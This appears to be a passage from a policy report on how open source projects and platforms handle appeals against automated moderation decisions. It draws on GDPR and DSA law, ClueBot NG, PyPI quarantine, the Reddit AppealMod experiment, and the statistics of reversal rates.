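Closing an ordinary pull request almost certainly falls short of the legal threshold for appeal rights. The contributor loses some hours of work and perhaps some goodwill towards the project, but can still use the change in a fork.

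A refused bug bounty has a better chance of carrying appeal rights because money is at stake. If a company promises $2,000 for every valid report of a certain kind, an automatic refusal could have a legal effect by denying the researcher a payment owed under a contract. If the company pays only at its discretion, the researcher would have to show that the loss was significant to them. The CJEU's ruling on an Austrian phone contract worth €10 a month is weak support for counting any small loss, because the ruling was about the right to an explanation. A filter that reads only the report also judges the researcher less directly than one that uses their record of past reports.

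An account ban closely resembles what happened to the Uber drivers only if the person's income depends on the account. A ban from one volunteer project usually ends no contract and costs no wages. A ban from GitHub itself could shut a professional developer out of many projects at once, so it is much more likely to count as a serious effect. Lists of denounced users fall somewhere in between. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, a project that publishes such a list might itself be making the decision if other projects block almost everyone on it. A person on the list would still have to show that the combined exclusion seriously affected them.

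**A rejected change that a job depended on** is the most difficult case. Suppose a contractor gets paid only when a project merges their work, and a bot closes it. The contractor loses income, and Slaughter and May reports that under the ICO's draft, whether an effect is significant depends on context. However, SCHUFA produced its scores for lenders to use, while a project doesn't review code to tell employers whom to pay. A court would probably hesitate to make volunteers responsible for a payment arrangement that the contractor and client chose, particularly if the bot had assessed only the code.

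The contractor's claim would be stronger against the client. If the client used software to rank developers by their merged pull requests and ended contracts with those at the bottom, it would be making an automated decision about their work. Article 22 could apply to the client, and Article 86 might also apply if the ranking system used AI. The project whose bot closed the pull requests would have supplied some of the data, perhaps without knowing it.

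### What projects must do and what they could borrow

For projects that the GDPR covers, other articles may matter more than Article 22. Article 15 gives people a right of access to the personal data an organisation holds about them. Article 5 requires the data to be accurate and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. These duties apply whether or not a decision was automated or significant. A contributor on a public list of denounced users could therefore ask what the project has stored and dispute a false entry. Correcting the entry would not oblige anyone to reopen or merge a pull request.

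A company that runs an open source project should assess any decisions about bounties or hiring separately from code review, because the law might cover an agent when it rejects a job applicant even if the same agent is exempt when it comments on a patch. The company also can't avoid the rules just by having an employee approve everything the agent recommends.

Volunteers not covered by these laws can still use some of the ideas. The easiest is the CJEU's suggestion to tell the person what would have changed the result, which often takes one sentence. Talking to someone before banning them takes longer, but the Uber case suggests that it is good evidence that a person really made the decision, and it may prevent a mistake. Landau and colleagues also advise agencies to start with systems that can't harm anyone if they malfunction. A project could apply this by having a new bot suggest labels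 to maintainers for a few months before letting it close anything.

EU and British law require human intervention only for automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A project with two volunteers could similarly guarantee human review of every ban, but review most closures only if a maintainer has time to read the contributor's comment.

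## How appeals work on online platforms

The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision only if it seriously affects them. EU law on online platforms lets people complain even when a site deletes a single comment. Large platforms therefore handle millions of appeals. Wikipedia and the main registry of Python packages handle far fewer and rely mostly on volunteers, so they are closer to an open source project.

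### The Digital Services Act step by step

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, took full effect in February 2024. It covers decisions by people as well as by software.

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's content must give a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes something, or suspends an account, because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The statement must give the facts, the law or term that the company applied, and why the content breached it. It must also disclose whether software found the content or took the decision, and tell the person where to seek redress. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, lists the platform's own appeals, outside dispute bodies and the courts as routes for redress. The article exempts deceptive commercial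 content sent in bulk.

Article 20 gives people at least six months to file an internal complaint with the platform online, free of charge. If the complaint shows that the content was lawful and within the terms, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. The text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* also requires a reasoned answer. Qualified staff must supervise these answers, and the platform can't reach them "solely on the basis of automated means". A model could still sort the complaints and draft every answer for an employee to approve, which raises the same question as Uber's risk team did about how much the employee contributes.

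Article 21 entitles people to take a dispute to any certified outside dispute body they choose. According to Prighter's text of the article, this includes complaints that the platform's internal system failed to resolve. The service costs users little or nothing because platforms pay the fees. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Platforms must engage with it in good faith, but its decision doesn't bind them.

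According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own terms rather than the law. Open source projects also mostly enforce their own rules, so the Digital Services Act is a useful precedent for appeals about private rules.

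Outside bodies handle far fewer cases. In the same six months they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

### Ten thousand decisions, mostly without the evidence

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that the last step can go wrong when a platform doesn't supply the disputed content. The centre, one of nine certified bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It asks the platform for the content in each eligible dispute and may decide for the user by default if it receives nothing within 30 days.

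The centre made 10,285 decisions, of which 7,378 (72%) were default decisions, made without reviewing the content. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them (59%). Disputes over account suspensions were the least likely to get a content review. More than 5,000 were eligible, but the centre could review the content in fewer than 150. Some platforms replied that they couldn't find the content, and others sent only the text of the user's profile.

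These reviewers have the independence and expertise that a small project struggles to find, but they cannot see the record or change the outcome. A default decision from the centre therefore does little for the user, because the platform can ignore it and leave the account suspended, whereas PhishDestroy's defaults take effect automatically.

Eder and colleagues report that content at TikTok ended up as another body, User Rights, had recommended in almost 90% of cases, compared with about 13% at Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok and less than 7% of the time at Meta's platforms. The researchers work for User Rights and for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success. That makes the poor results for Meta more credible, though Meta might blame some of them on weak decisions.

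User Rights first passes the complainant's explanation to the platform and asks it to reconsider. This step worked best, settling 35.8% of its completed cases without a ruling, although the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. A project could do the same by showing each objection to whoever runs the bot before involving anyone else.

### GitHub's decisions and a maintainer's

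GitHub also suspends accounts and disables repositories. Users contest these decisions through a form that covers two kinds of request. In an appeal, the user denies breaking the rules and supplies supporting information. In a request for reinstatement, the user accepts that there was a violation and agrees to follow the rules in future. GitHub's staff decide both. Projects would benefit from making the same distinction, because a contributor who did nothing wrong shouldn't have to admit to a violation to get back in.

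Copyright complaints follow a separate procedure under US law. A user whose content was removed can send a counter notice, which GitHub forwards to whoever complained. GitHub then restores the content after about two weeks unless that person goes to court. GitHub doesn't have to decide who is right, but it sometimes does look into the merits. In October 2020 it disabled youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the US recording industry. It restored the project the next month, after the maintainers' lawyers explained how the code worked.

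A maintainer's closure of a pull request is almost never a platform decision. The DSA defines content moderation as an activity of the service provider, and Article 17 applies when the provider considers content illegal or against its own terms. A maintainer who closes a request because it duplicates another is using GitHub's tools to enforce the project's rules. The closed request also normally stays online. If a contributor took the closure to an outside dispute body, the body would probably declare the case inadmissible. User Rights, one such body, did so with 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, and it considered about half of those disputes to be outside Article 21.

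The line is less clear when GitHub's own software is involved. If GitHub flags an account as spam, it can hide everything the account has posted, including pull requests that a maintainer wanted to read. This is GitHub's decision, which the maintainer can't reverse. Article 17 covers demotion in ranking only when the reason is illegality or a breach of the platform's terms. A tool that puts a pull request at the bottom of the queue for fitting the project's guidelines poorly would probably fall outside the article, even if GitHub built the tool.

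A project that runs its own hosting site might itself be the provider. Many such projects would still be exempt from Articles 20 and 21 of the DSA, which do not apply to companies with fewer than 50 staff and modest turnover. The DSA as a whole also concerns services normally provided for payment.

A platform can also require its volunteers to hear appeals, as Reddit does when community moderators ban users (Atreja, Im and colleagues, *AppealMod*, 2023). GitHub could ask the same of projects that ban people. Asking it for every closed pull request would be unreasonable, since closing one usually rejects a single piece of work rather than excluding a person.

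### Wikipedia's bot and Python's registry

ClueBot NG has removed vandalism from the English Wikipedia since 2010. It uses machine learning to score each new edit, and reverts the edit if the score passes a threshold. Its operators chose the threshold by deciding what share of good edits the bot could wrongly revert. The limit was originally 0.25%, and at that setting the bot caught about 55% of vandalism. They later lowered the limit to 0.1%, which reduced the share of vandalism caught to about 40%.

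Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism. At the old setting, the bot would catch 2,750 of them and wrongly revert about 238 good edits. At the new setting, it would catch 2,000 and wrongly revert 95, so the share of its reverts that are wrong would fall from about 8% to 4.5%. The operators accepted that the bot would miss another 750 acts of vandalism in order to spare about 143 good edits, which makes sense on Wikipedia because human patrollers catch much of what the bot misses.

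When the bot reverts an edit, it leaves a message on the editor's talk page with a link for reporting a mistake. The message also tells editors who believe their change was constructive to remove the warning and make the edit again. The bot doesn't normally revert the same person on the same page twice in a day, so the second edit usually stays unless a human objects. Volunteers review the reports later, but editors can redo the edit without waiting for that review. The page's public history shows both versions, so anyone can see what the bot did and undo it.

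This is hardly an appeal, since nobody has to examine the first decision or reply. For small mistakes it may be better than an appeal, because the person affected can correct the error in a minute. But it works only if the bot doesn't undo the correction. If a bot closed a pull request every time its author reopened it, the author would have no such remedy. ClueBot NG doesn't revert editors who have many edits and few warnings, so its mistakes affect mainly newcomers, much as ClawSweeper's do.

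Disputes are more serious on the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which most Python users install libraries, because removing a package can break other people's software and leaving a malicious one in place can let attackers into it. A policy called PEP 541 lists the grounds for removal, including malware, illegal content and registering a name only to reserve it. A package can't be removed just for being abandoned, because old releases have historical value. When PyPI's administrators need to reach a package's owner in a dispute, they try at least three times and give up after six weeks. They can refer unclear cases to the Python Software Foundation's packaging working group, which has the final say.

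In 2024 PyPI began letting administrators quarantine packages reported as suspected malware instead of removing them. Nobody can install a quarantined package, but its files remain. In the first few months administrators quarantined about 140 packages and released one, whose owner had removed code that was deliberately hard to read. People made these decisions, but quarantine would suit an automated filter even better because a wrong decision is easy to undo.

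| System | Notice | Record | Appeal reviewer | Deadline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA internal complaint | Statement of reasons, including any use of software | Held by the platform | The platform, under qualified staff | At least six months to complain | The platform must reverse a decision shown to be wrong |
| DSA outside body | The platform must mention this route | Whatever the platform sends | Certified body independent of the platform | Normally 90 days to decide | A decision the platform may ignore |
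| GitHub's own decisions | Message to the user; copyright notices are also public | Mostly held by GitHub | GitHub's staff, or a court for contested copyright claims | Article 20's six months, where it applies | Restored account or content |
| ClueBot NG | Message with a link for reporting mistakes | Public page history | Volunteers, or any editor who disagrees | None | The author or anyone else restores the edit |
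| PyPI | Attempts to reach the owner where the dispute requires it | Stored files, and public requests about names | Administrators, then the working group | Six weeks to reach the owner | Release from quarantine, or a decision on who keeps the name |

Only ClueBot NG lets the affected person reverse the decision without permission, which is possible because a bad edit is easy to remove again. Reopening a pull request is also easy to undo, but merging one is not.

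### A form that cut the queue

Atreja and colleagues tested a way to reduce the work of reviewing appeals without refusing any outright. Reddit's moderators permanently banned over 4.9 million users in 2021. A banned user could appeal with a one-line message that took a volunteer moderator much longer to investigate than it took to write. The researchers built a bot that replied with a form and hid the appeal from moderators until the user completed it.

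Users had to fill in an appeal form, where they copied out the reason for the ban, explained the rule in their own words, described what led them to break it and considered how they would behave in future. They also had to pick out the acceptable comments from a set of five. A human moderator decided every completed appeal.

For four months in 2022, the researchers randomly assigned people appealing bans from r/pics, a community of over 29 million users, to either this form or Reddit's ordinary process. About 70% of those who got the form never finished it, so moderators never saw their appeals, yet they granted roughly as many appeals in this group as in the other. Users also abandoned 91.3% of the toxic appeals, so moderators didn't have to read them.

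This is probably the best evidence that volunteers can ask appellants for more effort without rejecting more good cases. But the form mostly tested remorse and knowledge of the rules. It was for what GitHub calls reinstatement requests, and a person banned by mistake would have struggled to explain why they had misbehaved. Different kinds of people may also have succeeded, even though the totals were equal. Some users with good cases may have given up, while others may have done better because they learned from the form what to write.

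The experiment ended in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Faking a written reflection took effort then, but an agent can now produce one instantly. A project that copied the idea today would do better to ask for a failing test instead.

### What people want from a review

In a large online experiment on social media moderation, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020, *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*) presented participants with an unfavourable decision and either one of several forms of appeal or none. No form of appeal made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, or made people feel more in control. In what they wrote, participants disputed the decision itself as well as the use of automation, the inconsistency of the system and the purpose of moderation.

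Atreja and colleagues point out that this result comes from hypothetical scenarios in which nothing participants wrote could change the outcome. The experiment therefore shows that an appeal which always fails earns no goodwill, but it can't show how people react to one that sometimes succeeds.

Yurrita Semperena (2025) found more favourable results in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*. A study of 267 people varied whether an automated decision came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to appeal. Explanations and appeals made the process and the information seem fairer to people. Human oversight had no clear effect, but human intervention did help in a later study in the same thesis. These results may differ from the 2020 experiment's because the studies used different scenarios or described appeals differently, so a project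 shouldn't assume that an appeal link alone will satisfy anyone.

In a 2022 experiment by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues, participants compared review processes that differed in who reviewed the decision, how they reviewed it and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part in the review and a quick result. They also rated human review with participation as the fairest, partly because they thought it gave them the best chance of a favourable outcome.

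Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) followed up that last point in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, theorising that people see human reviewers as easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human reviewers. If people prefer human reviewers because they hope to influence them, that preference is little evidence that humans decide more accurately.

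For *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues ran nine workshops in which people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists designed their own solutions for contesting moderation decisions. Platforms have often wrongly removed posts by people in these groups. The participants wanted representation in how platforms decide, better communication and more compassion. The workshops averaged fewer than four participants each, so they provide ideas but don't measure what users in general want.

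The same study describes how Facebook's software suspended Native Americans whose surnames it flagged as false. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back by appealing, but Facebook did not change the software until the affected users went to the press.

### Why people do not appeal

Some of the people in Myers West's survey of social media users, which Lyons and colleagues cite, hadn't appealed because they didn't know how. The 230 who did appeal complained that some platforms told them they could appeal but didn't explain how, and that some never replied.

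People are much more likely to appeal when they know they can. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026) writes that Appeals Centre Europe received 23 cases on its first day in November 2024, when most people in the EU had never heard of such bodies, and 128 on the day it published its second report in May 2026. Hughes runs the centre and wants more people to use it, but it's hard to see what other than greater awareness would explain a jump on that day.

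Users may not read the notices they receive. In the trial run of the Reddit form, the bot's records showed that four of 88 ban messages had left out the reason. Of the 34 people who finished the form, 11 said they didn't know why they had been banned, although the message had included the reason, so the researchers made users copy it into the first box.

An explanation may not be enough for people who are afraid to appeal. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes interviews about public service decisions in the United States and India. People from marginalised communities needed to know why an office had refused them, but many still couldn't contest the refusal because they were afraid to or lacked legal knowledge. Yurrita Semperena found in interviews that people often depend on others for help when they challenge a decision. Are's *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of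 algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* describes barriers in the automated appeals themselves, faced by people such as activists and sex educators who had lost posts or accounts.

A first-time contributor to an open source project risks much less than someone who depends on public services, but may still not want to start by arguing with the maintainers. They also probably know nobody in the project who could tell them whether the bot is often wrong. This is another reason to be cautious in interpreting the low protest rate among contributors whose requests maintainers had flagged as slop.

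### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Platforms reversed 30% of the decisions that users appealed under the DSA. This rate covers only contested decisions, so it doesn't show what share of all decisions were wrong. Suppose two projects use the same bot, and at each project it closes 2,000 requests, 100 of them wrongly. One project requires a detailed appeal form, while the other offers a single button. Even if reviewers at both projects never make a mistake, the reversal rates could differ because the appeal process may affect which closures people contest.

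| | Detailed form | Single button |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals from the 100 people wrongly refused | 30 | 60 |
| Appeals from the 1,900 rightly refused | 20 | 540 |
| Total appeals | 50 | 600 |
| Share reversed | 60% | 10% |
| Reviewer hours, at 15 minutes each | 12.5 | 150 |

The bot is wrong 5% of the time in both projects. An outsider who compared the appeal success rates of 60% and 10% would conclude that the first project had a very inaccurate bot, and might miss that the second corrects twice as many mistakes. The Reddit experiment shows the same effect with real appeals. Moderators granted about the same number of appeals in both groups but saw only 30% as many in one, so they granted roughly three times the share of the appeals they saw in that group, even though the bans were no worse.

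Someone who wants to work back from a reversal rate *r* to an error rate *e* has to know how much likelier people are to appeal when the decision was wrong. If they are *k* times as likely, and reviewers are always right, then:

*e = r / [r + k(1 − r)]*

The Commission's reversal rate of 30% is consistent with very different error rates. If everyone were equally likely to appeal, the error rate would also be 30%. If wrongly treated people were ten times as likely to appeal as others, it would be about 4%, and if they were fifty times as likely, under 1%. If wrongly refused newcomers gave up and were only half as likely to appeal as determined spammers, it would be about 46%.

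The overturn rate can be higher still when organisations choose their cases carefully. Hughes reports that three campaign groups sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 1,000 disputes about content that platforms had left up, and that it overturned the platform's decision in 68% of those it reviewed. The groups monitor hate speech and would know which posts were the clearest breaches, so their complaints are valuable but don't represent everything platforms leave online.

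Default decisions also distort the reversal rate. If Appeals Centre Europe had counted them as reversals, users would have won 88% of its cases instead of 59%. User Rights includes them when it reports that the platform's decision was unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but the rate was 72.1% in cases where it carried out a substantive legal review. A project that automatically reopens requests after missing its own deadline should likewise record those separately from the mistakes that a reviewer found.

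A low reversal rate isn't reassuring either. PyPI released only one of about 140 quarantined packages, which could mean that its administrators chose well, that owners didn't notice, or that owners found it easier to upload the code under another name. Checking a random sample of uncontested decisions is the way to tell these explanations apart.

### What volunteers can copy

A bot can meet most of Article 17's requirements by stating the facts, the rule and the involvement of software in the closing message it already posts. The exemption for spam would also be useful to projects, since they shouldn't have to explain each closure to an account that sends a hundred identical requests.

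Projects could also adopt ClueBot NG's second attempt by having a bot reopen a closed request when its author posts a command, then leave that request for a person to judge. The limit of one pending appeal per account would have to apply here too, because agents would learn to post the command every time. If a person closed the request again, that decision would be final in most cases. For a suspicious but possibly valuable request, a bot could imitate PyPI by applying a "held" label and skipping the automated tests, which keeps the request open without using the project's computing time.

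Setting an acceptable error rate in advance is a good idea, but small projects can do it only roughly. To be about 95% confident that a bot wrongly closes fewer than 0.1% of good requests, a project would have to test it on about 3,000 good requests without a mistake. A limit of 1% needs only about 300, which a busy project could collect from its past merges. Most of these would come from people the project already trusted, so it should add some from newcomers.

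Dispute bodies like those under Article 21 need paid staff. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a case, even though platforms pay its fees, and by then a pull request may conflict with the rest of the code. Volunteers can't promise an answer by a fixed date either, unless an acceptable default takes effect when they miss it. PyPI's experience suggests that money helps most with administrative requests. Requests about package names and lost accounts had piled up for months, and in 2024 the Python Software Foundation hired a support specialist to handle them. A foundation that hosts many projects could hire one such person to answer appeals about bans and track overdue cases for all of them, while each project's maintainers continued to judge the code.
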